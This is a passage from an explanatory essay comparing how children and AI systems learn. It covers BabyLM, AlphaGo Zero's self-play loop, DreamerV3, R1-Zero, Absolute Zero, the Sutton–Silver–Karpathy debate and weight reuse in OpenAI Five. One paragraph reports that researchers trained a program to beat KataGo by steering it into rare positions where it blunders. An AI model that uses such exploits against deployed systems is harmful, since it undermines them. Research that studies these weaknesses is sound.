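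Other results suggest that babies acquire some of this knowledge after birth. When a block hides the middle of a rod and the two visible ends move together, four-month-olds respond as if they were seeing one rod, while newborns respond as if they were seeing two pieces. The change could come from learning or from the brain maturing on an inherited schedule. Young chicks can treat a partly hidden triangle as whole with very little visual experience, so an animal can inherit this kind of perception, but that does not show that humans do.

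Core knowledge in newborns would be consistent with both Zador's view and Byrnes's, since some of it could come from the brainstem. It would mean that learning begins with a few useful assumptions about the world. Engineers can provide such assumptions too. Zador's example is the convolutional network, whose wiring relies on the fact that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture.

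### The data gap in language

Zador wrote in 2019 that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old's language abilities. Language models have since overtaken small children, but by reading vastly more than any child hears. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) puts a child's input at 100,000 to a million words a month, and at no more than about 30 to 40 million by age three. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses an estimate of about 100 million words by age 13, with a range of 50 to 200 million. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives about 350 million by college age.

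| Learner | Approximate number of words |
|---|---|
| Child, by age 3 | At most 3 to 4 × 10^7 |
| Child, by age 13 | 10^8 |
| Student, by college age | 3.5 × 10^8 |
| Pythia, a family of small language models | 2.3 × 10^11 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 × 10^13 |

Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11.5 trillion words at 1.3 tokens per word. That is more than 100,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard. Developers of the most capable models rarely publish such figures.

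The gap is much smaller when measured in computation. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, so the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about six times Cotra's estimate of 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime. A child may need so little data partly because its brain does much more computation per word than the model does, although most of that computation has nothing to do with language.

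Children also become better at learning words as they grow. The 2026 study of word learning found that children accumulate evidence for words at an accelerating rate in early childhood, while language models, even those trained on speech addressed to children, accumulate it at a constant proportional rate. The difference may come from innate structure, but children can also use what they already know about people, objects and conversation to work out new words.

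### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023, researchers have competed in BabyLM to train language models on amounts of text that a person might encounter. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the competition's two aims as developing better methods for training on little data and building a scientific model of how people learn language. The Strict track allows up to 100 million words and the Strict-Small track up to 10 million. Since 2025, the organisers have also limited leaderboard entries to about ten passes through the data.

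The standard 100-million-word collection only partly resembles a child's experience. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it contains about 29 million words of speech to children and 26 million from children's stories. Most of the rest comes from film subtitles, simplified Wikipedia articles and conversations between adults.

One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Other tests cover general knowledge, reasoning about text, and how closely the model resembles people, such as whether human readers slow down at words the model rates as unlikely.

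In 2025 the challenge received 32 models. Some were about as accurate on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They did worse than people on GLUE, a set of comprehension tasks, and scored close to chance on a test of world knowledge. In the Strict track, the best baseline, which used the previous year's winning design, had an overall average of 43.5, and the best new entry had 39.0. In the Strict-Small track, two entries reached 42.3, compared with 37.4 for the best baseline. New training objectives and architectures helped more than presenting the material in a planned order, which was the most popular idea.

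The 2026 edition of BabyLM adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. Its workshop is scheduled for late October, so only interim scores exist (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score posted for the new track by 6 May was 80.75%. The larger of two Pythia models in *Reading Without a Reader* scored 80.5% after training on about 2,300 times as much text. Pythia's developers were not trying to limit its training data, so this ratio exaggerates the advantage of the BabyLM methods, but the BabyLM score shows that a model can reach this level of grammar without billions of words.

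Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition have argued that children hear too little evidence to learn certain rules of grammar, so they must inherit some of the knowledge. This is known as the poverty of the stimulus argument. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) conclude from the first BabyLM challenge that models can learn robust generalisations about language from about as much data as a human gets. This weakens the argument for those rules, although a child couldn't plausibly learn the way the models did. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) says that earlier studies mostly tested single phenomena, with inconsistent training and evaluation.

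Grammar also seems to be the easier part. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months of age. As the amount of data grew, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved less on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text. Results varied considerably depending on which child's transcripts a model was trained on. Charpentier and colleagues also found that models trained on so little data did not learn to pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, as larger language models can.

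### What word counts leave out

A child hears "cup" while looking at one, reaching for it and perhaps watching someone drink. In a 2024 study, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues tested how much a network could learn from this kind of pairing. They used 61 hours of video, about 1% of one child's waking life, from a head-mounted camera the child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match some 600,000 video frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances, without any built-in rules about how words refer to things.

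The researchers then gave the network a word and four pictures from the child's recordings. It picked the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On pictures of objects against a plain background, which looked quite different from the child's surroundings, it scored only about 35%. The experiment shows that a generic network can learn to match some nouns to objects from a small sample of one child's experience. But people had already transcribed the speech, and the network went through the same recordings many times.

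Vision is unlikely to explain most of why children can learn language from far fewer words than language models need, since children who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently. Sighted children do take in a lot of visual data. If each of the roughly two million fibres in a child's optic nerves carried one byte a second, 16,000 waking hours, or about four years, would bring in 10^14 bytes. Llama 3's training text, at about four bytes per token, comes to 6 × 10^13. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has used a similar calculation to argue that children do not learn from less data than language models do. But much of the visual data is repetitive, because successive views of a room contain much the same information.

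So far, adding pictures hasn't helped BabyLM models much either. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry trained on images and text beat the organisers' baselines, and they dropped the separate track for 2026. Those models learned mostly from captions, which are very unlike what a child experiences.

Children also choose what to experience. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* contrasts animals with the usual artificial networks, which passively receive whatever data people give them. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein placed two kittens in a carousel so that one walked and pulled the other along. Both saw much the same things, but only the kitten that walked learned to guide its movements normally by sight. An infant who drops a spoon is running a small experiment, and can repeat it until the result is no longer surprising.

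Other people help select a child's data too. Patricia Kuhl and colleagues found in 2003 that American nine-month-olds learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds from a person who played with them, but not from recordings of the same speakers. The 2025 BabyLM challenge included an artificial version of this, in which a larger language model corrected or scored the learner's sentences. None of the entries that used this method outperformed the models in the Strict track. Unlike a person, a teacher model that comments on text cannot point to a cup or notice what the learner is looking at.

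The comparison also omits the natural selection that shaped the child's brain, which some writers treat as missing training data. Andrej Karpathy has compared the pretraining of language models with evolution. But the genome could hold only a tiny part of the text used to train a language model. At about 3 bits per token, Llama 3's training text contains about 4.5 × 10^13 bits, 7,500 times the genome's capacity. If inheritance accounts for much of the data gap, it must do so through rules that help a child learn more from each experience.

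A short rule can greatly reduce the data a network needs, as it does in convolutional networks for images. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) looks for a similar effect in language by training a network on other structured material, such as piano music, before training it on text. Nobody yet knows which rules evolution supplied for language, or how much training text they would save.

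## What programs have learned without human examples

Language models learn from text that people wrote, but a program that plays a game can produce its own data. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way in 2017 and became stronger than any earlier program or person. Other programs have since learned chess, video games and parts of Minecraft, starting from random weights. In each case, the game ran quickly on a computer and the computer could calculate the reward. Researchers disagree about whether the same approach could produce general intelligence, or whether a machine must first learn from human data.

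### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of it. AlphaGo Lee, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate moves from human games. AlphaGo Zero instead started with random weights and learned by self-play, playing against copies of itself.

Its neural network takes in a board position and produces two outputs: a probability for each possible move, and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses the network to look ahead. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the training as a loop:

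1. Before each move, the search runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet evaluated. The network estimates who is winning there, and the search adds that estimate to the running average of every move that led to the position.
2. Simulations favour moves with a good average, and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. The best moves therefore collect the most simulations.
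3. The program plays one of these moves and repeats the search for the next position until the game ends. The rules then determine the winner.
4. The training program adjusts the network by gradient descent. It brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's, and its estimate of the winner closer to the actual result.
5. After every 1,000 adjustments, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the self-play.

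Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 50% and move B 20%, but the search spends 240 of its 1,600 simulations on A and 1,200 on B. The training targets are then 15% for A and 75% for B. Next time, the network will rate B higher, and the search will begin with better suggestions.

In symbols, the network reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's estimate of it, π is the search's probability for each move, and p is the network's.

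The search improves even a random network because some simulations near the end of a game reach finished positions, which the rules score exactly. The network first learns to judge positions close to the end. The search can then use those judgements to evaluate slightly earlier positions, and so on back towards the opening.

Self-play also keeps the feedback informative. A random network would lose every game against a champion and learn almost nothing from the results. Against a copy of itself, it wins about half the time, so each result gives it close to one bit of information. The search also gives the network a target for every move. Most of the learning therefore comes from gradients, and selection happens only when a new network has to beat the old one.

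### Its games, days and hardware

Silver and colleagues ran the loop for three days, during which the program played 4.9 million games. After three hours it was greedily capturing stones, like a human beginner. After 19 hours its games showed the basics of territory and keeping groups of stones alive. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, and after 72 hours it beat that program 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

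Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the program as accumulating thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days of self-play. The learning was fast only in calendar time, because it took 4.9 million games, which a person playing ten a day would need about 1,340 years to complete.

The finished program played its matches on one machine with four TPUs, which greatly understates the hardware needed for training. Silver and colleagues used 64 GPUs and 19 servers just to adjust the network. A self-play move took about 0.4 seconds, so at 200 moves a game, 4.9 million games would take one machine more than 12 years. Finishing them in three days would require about 1,500 such machines.

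At 1,600 simulations a move, the three-day run evaluated about 1.6 × 10^12 positions. A network of that size needs roughly 2 × 10^10 FLOP per position, so the total was about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The program learned Go from random weights with about 3% of the computation Cotra estimates for a human lifetime, and more than 18 orders of magnitude less than she estimates for evolution.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, reported a program called QZero that also started without human games but used no search during training. After five months on seven GPUs, it reached about the level of the original AlphaGo, well below AlphaGo Zero. Although chips had improved a great deal since AlphaGo Zero was trained in 2017, the result shows that search makes this kind of learning faster but isn't essential to it.

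### What people still supplied

Silver and colleagues built some knowledge of Go into AlphaGo Zero and listed what they had included, although *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls the program's method "truly learning from scratch". They gave the program the complete rules, which its search used to work out the position after each move and to score finished games. The network's layout matched the grid of the board, and the program used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. They also chose a scoring system that a computer can apply to any final position, because the usual human rules are unclear when a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries.

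AlphaGo Zero's weights started out random, but its design was the result of decades of research. The network's structure came from image recognition. In a comparison on the same games, this structure raised AlphaGo's Elo rating by more than 600 points over the older one, and combining two networks into one added about another 600. A lead of 600 points means winning roughly 97% of games. Silver and colleagues also tuned the search settings with a network from an earlier run.

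AlphaZero removed some of its predecessor's specialised parts. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applies one algorithm to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The algorithm no longer assumes that rotating the board leaves the game unchanged, which is false in chess because pawns move in one direction. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that AlphaZero also dropped the test that each new network had to pass before replacing the previous one. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training, but self-play during those hours ran on 5,000 TPUs.

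MuZero, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2020, no longer needed the rules for planning. It learned to predict the rewards, good moves and likely winner after a series of actions, and searched through those predictions. It still trained in real games, where separate software enforced the rules, determined the winner and listed the legal moves in the current position. The survey's description of MuZero as operating without predefined game rules is therefore true only inside the search.

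| Program | Games it learned | Human games as examples | Rules in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Go | Yes | Supplied |
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | No | Supplied |
| AlphaZero | Go, chess, shogi | No | Supplied |
| MuZero | Go, chess, shogi, Atari | No | Learned |

All four programs had a simulator, a clear reward and a network that people had designed. The simulator is the hardest of these to provide for most human work. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games had been a one-hour real-world experiment, running them one after another would have taken 560 years. Rewards are also hard to define outside games, because no rule determines whether a scientific career or a friendship has succeeded.

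Self-play can leave a program with weaknesses even when the simulator and the reward are perfect. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, an open-source Go program that uses methods similar to AlphaZero's. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, by tricking it into serious blunders rather than by playing well. KataGo had trained on millions of games against itself, but these had not prepared it for positions that rarely came up in them.

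### Minecraft and Atari

Minecraft is closer to the real world than Go is. The player sees only part of a large landscape and must complete a long series of steps before most rewards. To find a diamond, a player typically has to collect wood, make tools, mine stone, smelt iron and dig deep underground.

Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that their program DreamerV3 was the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a planned series of lessons. DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts the outcome and reward of each action the program might take. The program then practises on short sequences that the model generates, so each minute of real play supports many minutes of simulated practice. Hafner and colleagues used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots.

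DreamerV3 trained for 100 million steps of Minecraft, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps a second. It was rewarded for each of 12 items, from a log to the diamond itself, so it could earn rewards before finding a diamond, much as programs in Avida were rewarded for simpler functions. The researchers also made blocks break faster, because a program that acts at random rarely holds a button down long enough to break one. They let DreamerV3 make tools with single commands.

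Human examples have made a harder version of the task possible. In 2022 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network on about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The network used ordinary mouse and keyboard controls and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games. A network that started with random weights earned almost no reward from the same reinforcement learning. The two projects used different controls and rewards, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much the videos contributed, but it suggests that human data helps most when random actions rarely achieve anything.

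Atari games provide a better record of how quickly learning from random weights has improved. In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, which learned to play from the screen and the score. It trained on each game for 200 million frames, or 926 hours at 60 frames a second. A professional human tester had practised for about two hours. EfficientZero, published in 2021, practised for about as long as the tester.

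| Program | Frames per game | Hours of play | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 200 million | 926 | Over 75% of the tester's score on 29 of 49 games |
| MuZero (2020) | 20 billion | 92,600 | Far above the human level on most of 57 games |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 400,000 | 1.9 | Median score above the human level on 26 games |

EfficientZero reached roughly DQN's level with two hours of experience, a five-hundredth of what DQN used. It adapted MuZero's approach and learned more from each frame, partly by training its model to predict what later frames would look like. EfficientZero V2, published in 2024, scored higher with the same two hours. Each program started with a blank network, so better algorithms alone account for the six-year reduction in data from DQN to EfficientZero.

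The 26 games exclude some of the hardest, such as Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player has to climb ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the human baseline on all 57 games, but it needed tens of billions of frames for each. Ten billion frames is more than five years of continuous play. A blank network can now learn about as quickly as a person when rewards are frequent, but it may still need thousands of times as much practice when they are rare.

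### What "zero" means for language models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning, without seeing worked solutions during that training. It tried mathematics and programming problems, and a program rewarded it for correct final answers. Its accuracy on a single attempt at the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its solutions also became longer, and it began to check and correct its own work.

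R1-Zero began with DeepSeek-V3-Base rather than with random weights. That model had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a vast number of solutions that people had written. Zichen Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that the base model sometimes reconsidered its own reasoning before any reinforcement learning. People had also written the problems used in reinforcement learning and supplied their answers. The "zero" in R1-Zero's name therefore means only that this later stage used no worked examples.

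Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in May 2025, removed the human-written problems as well. A single language model proposes tasks about short programs and tries to solve them. For example, it might write a program that removes duplicates from a list and sorts the rest, and choose the input [3, 1, 3]. The computer runs the program and gets [1, 3]. The model may then have to predict that output, find an input that produces it, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs.

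The model gets no reward for proposing a task that it always or never solves. Otherwise the reward is one minus its success rate, so a task it solves a quarter of the time has a reward of 0.75. This encourages difficult but possible tasks, as POET did for obstacle courses. Zhao and colleagues reported that their model did better on average at mathematics and programming than similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-chosen problems.

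But Absolute Zero began with Qwen2.5, a family of models trained on up to 18 trillion tokens. Bigger models also gained more, with the three-billion-weight model improving by 5.7 percentage points and the 14-billion-weight model by 13.2. This suggests self-play built on abilities from pretraining, the earlier training on text.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) later trained two small networks together, starting from random weights. One network, the generator, writes programs in a minimal language much like the one in the BFF experiments, and a computer runs them to produce sequences of bytes. The other, the learner, tries to predict each byte from those before it. The generator earns rewards for sequences that help the learner keep improving.

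Cowsik and colleagues reward a sequence according to how closely the changes it would make to the learner's weights match the direction those weights have recently been moving. They first considered rewarding sequences the learner found hard to predict, but a generator can always make a sequence harder by adding random bytes, which teach nothing. With the reward they chose, random bytes earn little because the changes they cause don't point in any consistent direction. Sequences the learner has already mastered also earn little, because they cause hardly any change.

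The generator found programs for recognisable mathematical sequences. A program for the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, appeared within 512 rounds. Cowsik and colleagues drew 164 million programs at random and found none that produced the sequence, so random sampling would probably have taken more than 53,000 rounds. The learner became better at predicting English text, images, music and speech, although it had never trained on any of them. After seeing enough examples, it could also reverse strings of characters with nearly 100% accuracy.

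Human choices still played a part. Cowsik and colleagues picked the reward after trying several, and used samples of web text and DNA to choose settings such as how quickly the networks learned. On text and code, the learner did worse than one trained on a human-designed artificial grammar. The networks had fewer than 25 million weights, so nobody knows whether the gains would continue at the size of a useful language model.

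Even a much larger version could not gain every kind of knowledge this way. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish universal structure, such as repetition and nesting, from contingent information, which depends on how our world happens to be. A program can discover that patterns repeat without observing anything outside the computer, but to learn the boiling point of mercury or the French word for bread, it needs data from people, sensors or experiments.

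### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that AI systems will reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from the results of their own actions. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. They argue that training on human data will stop producing improvements because the data contains only what people already know. But an agent gains experience as long as it acts, and they expect that experience to become more useful as the agent improves.

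Silver and colleagues trained a second copy of AlphaGo Zero's network to imitate strong human players. The copy was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught version beat it at Go within 24 hours of training. Training by imitation rewards a network for choosing the most typical human move, which isn't always the best one.

Silver and Sutton also imagine machines trained on the reasoning of earlier ages. One that imitated people of a few thousand years ago might explain events as the work of spirits, and one that imitated physicists of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. To discover that its assumptions were wrong, such a machine would have to make predictions and test them against the world. Silver and Sutton propose basing rewards on measurable results, such as a person's heart rate for a fitness assistant or exam scores for a tutor.

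Sutton went further in *Richard Sutton* (2025), an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, and called language models a dead end. He objected that a model trained to predict text learns what a person would say rather than what will happen, and has no goal that would make an answer right or wrong. "The scalable method is you learn from experience," he said.

This objection is weaker for models that go on to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero had a goal and received automatic feedback on whether it had succeeded. Imitation also doesn't necessarily set a permanent limit. AlphaGo Master began with human games and then used self-play to surpass every human player. AlphaGo Zero beat Master, but Master also used hand-made features and an older way of evaluating positions, so the match doesn't show that human games held Master back.

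In *The Era of Experience*, a talk in Cambridge, Silver (2025) cited AlphaZero, AlphaProof and the Disco learning rules as examples of learning from experience. Of the three, only AlphaProof goes beyond games, proving theorems in formal mathematics. It learned from about 100,000 human-written proofs before generating 100 million more. This is evidence that experience can greatly extend human data, but not that a machine could have done without that data.

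### Karpathy's reply

Andrej Karpathy answered Sutton in a blog post called *Animals vs Ghosts* in October 2025 and developed the argument in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel later that month. He thinks Sutton is wrong to use animals as a model for learning from nothing. A zebra can run soon after birth because evolution has already supplied most of the ability. If a newborn zebra had to move its muscles at random until something earned a reward, it would not survive long enough to learn.

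Engineers can't rerun evolution, so Karpathy sees pretraining on human text as a practical substitute, which he calls "our crappy evolution". Pretraining gives a network a starting point from which reinforcement learning can succeed often enough to be useful. He accepts that AlphaZero did better without human games, but thinks Go is too simple and closed for us to learn much from it about the real world.

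Karpathy's best evidence comes from attempts to train programs without a head start from human examples. His own program for using web pages almost never earned a reward, and OpenAI's Minecraft program failed without its training videos. His zebra example is weaker evidence. Zador's examples suggest that much animal movement is innate, but if Byrnes is right, most of the human brain begins with a learning algorithm and little useful knowledge. A machine might then need a good algorithm and a few innate rewards instead of trillions of words.

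Human text is also an odd replacement for evolution, because it supplies facts and habits of speech that no genome could hold but lacks most of what an animal knows about its own body. Karpathy recognises part of this problem. In the interview, he distinguished the knowledge a model picks up in pretraining from the general ability to solve problems, and suggested that too much memorised knowledge may hold models back. He would like to keep a smaller "cognitive core" and let the model look facts up.

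Cowsik and colleagues similarly distinguish universal structure from contingent information, and their results suggest that a network can learn a little of the universal structure without any human text. If that approach worked at a much larger scale, Karpathy could be right that a learner needs a good starting point but wrong about where that starting point has to come from.

Sutton told Patel that a system could in theory start with human knowledge and then learn from experience, but that researchers who begin this way tend to become attached to that approach and neglect methods that would improve with more computation. Since 2024, however, the laboratories that built language models have also put a great deal of effort into reinforcement learning, which is evidence against his claim about researchers.

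EQT Ventures, an investor in Silver's new company, replies to Karpathy differently, pointing out that evolution had no existing intelligence to imitate. But like Clune's appeal to evolution, this doesn't show whether engineers could get the same result in a practical amount of time.

Silver proposes to solve the problem of time with simulated worlds, which can run faster than the real one and in many copies. Sutton, his former co-author, disagrees. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast, he and Javed, his co-founder at the start-up Oak Lab, argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator and call synthetic data "a big mistake". A simulator is only useful for training if it contains the problems the agent will later meet. This is easy for Go because the simulator is the game itself, but nobody knows which features of the real world a simulation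 must include to produce language or science.

The evidence so far favours Karpathy's view of how to build a broadly capable system, since every such system began with human text. But it does not show that human text is necessary, because few people have tried to build a general system without it, and none have used nearly as much computation as goes into language models.

### Silver's company

Silver left Google DeepMind to test his view. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, was registered in London in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he wants it to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Superintelligence here means AI that surpasses people in every important way. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the planned system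 as a "superlearner" that would progress from simple movements to intellectual breakthroughs without pretraining. Both work for Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company.

Investors have funded the company heavily, though its idea is untested. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* reported that Sequoia was leading negotiations over about $1 billion, which would be the largest first funding round of any European start-up. The company ultimately raised $1.1 billion. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reported that it was worth $5 billion by September. The new co-founders include Junhyuk Oh, who led the work on the Disco rules. In June, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would train on Nvidia's Vera Rubin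 chips in Google's data centres.

Ineffable Intelligence calls its simulated worlds "crucibles". FutureSearch's *In which domain will Ineffable Intelligence's first headline public result be* (2026) describes them as large worlds with realistic physics and millions of interacting agents. The founders hope that simple goals will lead the agents to develop tools, trade and communication. This approach resembles open-ended evolution, except that each agent would also learn during its lifetime. It may stall, as earlier artificial worlds did.

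In Sequoia Capital's *David Silver and Lasse Espeholt of Ineffable Intelligence* (2026), a podcast released on 13 October, Silver predicted strong evidence for his approach within a year and superintelligence within three. Ineffable Intelligence had not published a paper, a benchmark result or a demonstration by 14 November 2026, according to *When will Ineffable Intelligence publish its first public technical artifact* (2026) by FutureSearch, a forecasting company. FutureSearch's median forecast for the first of these is November 2027. It considers a game or simulated environment the most likely setting for the company's first major result, at 50%. Even an impressive result of this kind could leave Karpathy's objection unanswered if the agents could not apply what they had learned outside the simulation.

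## Reusing earlier learning instead of restarting

A rat that has learned a maze passes on its genes but can't pass on that knowledge, because the connections that changed as it learned disappear when it dies. People also pass on culture, but each child has to absorb it through years of listening and practice. Neural networks don't have this limit, because anyone with a network's weights can copy them exactly. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights fills 140 gigabytes, which can be copied in less than two and a half minutes at a gigabyte a second. Copying the weights avoids repeating the training, which took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP for the version of Llama 3 of that size.

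The fourth premise of the argument from slowness rules out the kind of head start that copied weights provide. The premise could still be partly right if each new system had to discard most of what earlier ones had learned. Engineers begin some of their best models with random weights, and a network that keeps learning for a long time can forget old skills or lose the ability to learn new ones.

### Four ways to carry learning over

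- **Fine-tuning** trains an existing network further on new data or a new task. It carries over all the weights, so the architecture normally has to stay the same.
- **Distillation** trains a new network, the student, to produce the same outputs as an old one, the teacher. It carries over behaviour instead of weights, so the student can have a different architecture. The student learns only what the teacher's outputs reveal on the examples it sees.
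- **Network growth** adds units or layers to a trained network. It carries over the old weights and, if engineers set the new ones carefully, the old behaviour too.
- **Continual learning** means that one network keeps learning as new data and tasks arrive, with no planned end. Ideally, it carries over both the network's skills and its ability to acquire more.

Growing a network works best if the new parts don't disturb the old ones. Suppose a unit sends a signal of 3 through a weight of 2, so the next unit receives 6. An engineer adds another unit with random incoming weights, and it sends a signal of 0.7. If its outgoing weight is 0, the next unit still receives 3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0 = 6, and the network behaves as before. Training can then move that weight away from 0 if the new signal is useful. If the incoming weights were also 0, the new unit would send no signal, all its derivatives would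 be 0, and it would never learn.

### OpenAI Five

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) kept one network learning for ten months while they repeatedly changed both the network and its task. Their program, OpenAI Five, learned the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five characters each try to destroy the other team's base, by playing against itself. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the program makes some 20,000 decisions for each character in that time.

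OpenAI Five began training on 30 June 2018 with random weights. On 13 April 2019, it beat the world champion team, OG, by two games to none. It then played 7,257 online games against the public and won 99.4% of them. These games used only 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written rules chose which items to buy.

The game's publisher released new versions during those ten months, and the researchers kept adding heroes, items and information for the network to use. Engineers would usually respond to such changes by training a new network. Berner and colleagues instead converted the old one, with a set of methods they called surgery. The right method depended on the change:

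- To add units to an ordinary layer, they gave the new units random incoming weights and outgoing weights of 0.
- To add information, such as the time until certain creatures appear, they connected the new input with weights of 0.
- To double the main recurrent layer, they had to accept a small disturbance, because its units feed signals back to each other. They gave the new connections random weights as large as possible without noticeably reducing the program's skill.
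- To add an action or change a rule, they tried to introduce it gradually, from 0% of training games to 100%.

The researchers learned to make changes gradually from their experience with buyback, an action in which a player pays to revive a dead hero immediately. At first, a hand-written rule controlled buyback. When the researchers handed control to the network all at once, the network used it badly, and the program began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback.

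OpenAI Five trained for 180 days within the ten months and had used 770 petaflop/s-days by its match against OG. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 FLOP per second for a day, so the total was about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP. This counts only the machines that adjusted the weights, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost.

After the match, OpenAI trained a second program from random weights, with the final version of the game, network and code. This program, called Rerun, took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth as much as the original. It won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. (The main text gives 12 June 2019 as the end of this run and an appendix gives 12 July. Only the later date fits two months, since the run began on 18 May.)

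Berner and colleagues used Rerun to estimate how much time surgery had saved. If they had restarted instead of performing each of about twenty major surgeries, at two months per restart, the project would have taken 40 months instead of ten. They call this a naive comparison, because they would have made fewer changes if each one had meant a restart. Their list of changes has only 15 dates, some with several changes, and 15 restarts would have taken 30 months. Early restarts would have saved time by not needing to reach champion level, but they would have lacked the improved settings that Rerun used.

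Rerun produced a better player with much less computation, but it depended on the environment, code and settings that the researchers had developed during the first ten months, so they could not have started it in 2018. The two runs together used 920 petaflop/s-days, whereas twenty runs the size of Rerun would have used 3,000. Surgery also gave the researchers a skilled player for testing features that matter only in strong play. They switched to a new version of the game eight days before the match with OG, which they could not have done if they had needed to restart.

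Rerun shows that continuing to train an existing network has a drawback, since the original network stopped improving at a lower level than the fresh one reached. While people are still changing the task, it makes sense to keep the trained network and restart once the design has settled.

Starting over caused a problem that the original run had avoided. Rerun had every item available from the beginning, including Divine Rapier, a powerful weapon that a hero drops when killed. Once the program began to use it, its play got worse, and it improved again only when the researchers repeated the experiment without the item. The original program had encountered Divine Rapier later, after a change to how it shared rewards within the team.

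### Reincarnating reinforcement learning

*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) proposed making this kind of reuse normal practice. At the time, most reinforcement learning experiments started from random weights, even when they tested a small change to an existing program. Testing one method on more than 50 Atari games, with five runs of each, took over 1,000 GPU-days.

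In one experiment on ten Atari games, copies of DQN that had already trained for 200 million frames trained for another 20 million with a better optimiser and other improvements. They then performed as well as copies trained from random weights for 400 million frames with the better optimiser. The extra training took a few hours on one GPU, compared with a week for training from random weights. Even counting the original 200 million frames, the reused copies needed only a little over half as much play.

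Fine-tuning kept DQN's small, old architecture, and further training brought less and less improvement. Agarwal and colleagues therefore developed a form of distillation called QDagger. The new network first learns to choose the same actions as the old one. The training program then gradually reduces the reward for imitation, so the new network can outperform the old one.

Agarwal and colleagues hoped researchers would publish their trained game-playing programs for others to improve, as researchers in language and vision already did. Since then, much of the reuse in reinforcement learning has started with language models instead. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, began with a network already trained on trillions of tokens of text.

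### Base models in 2025 and 2026

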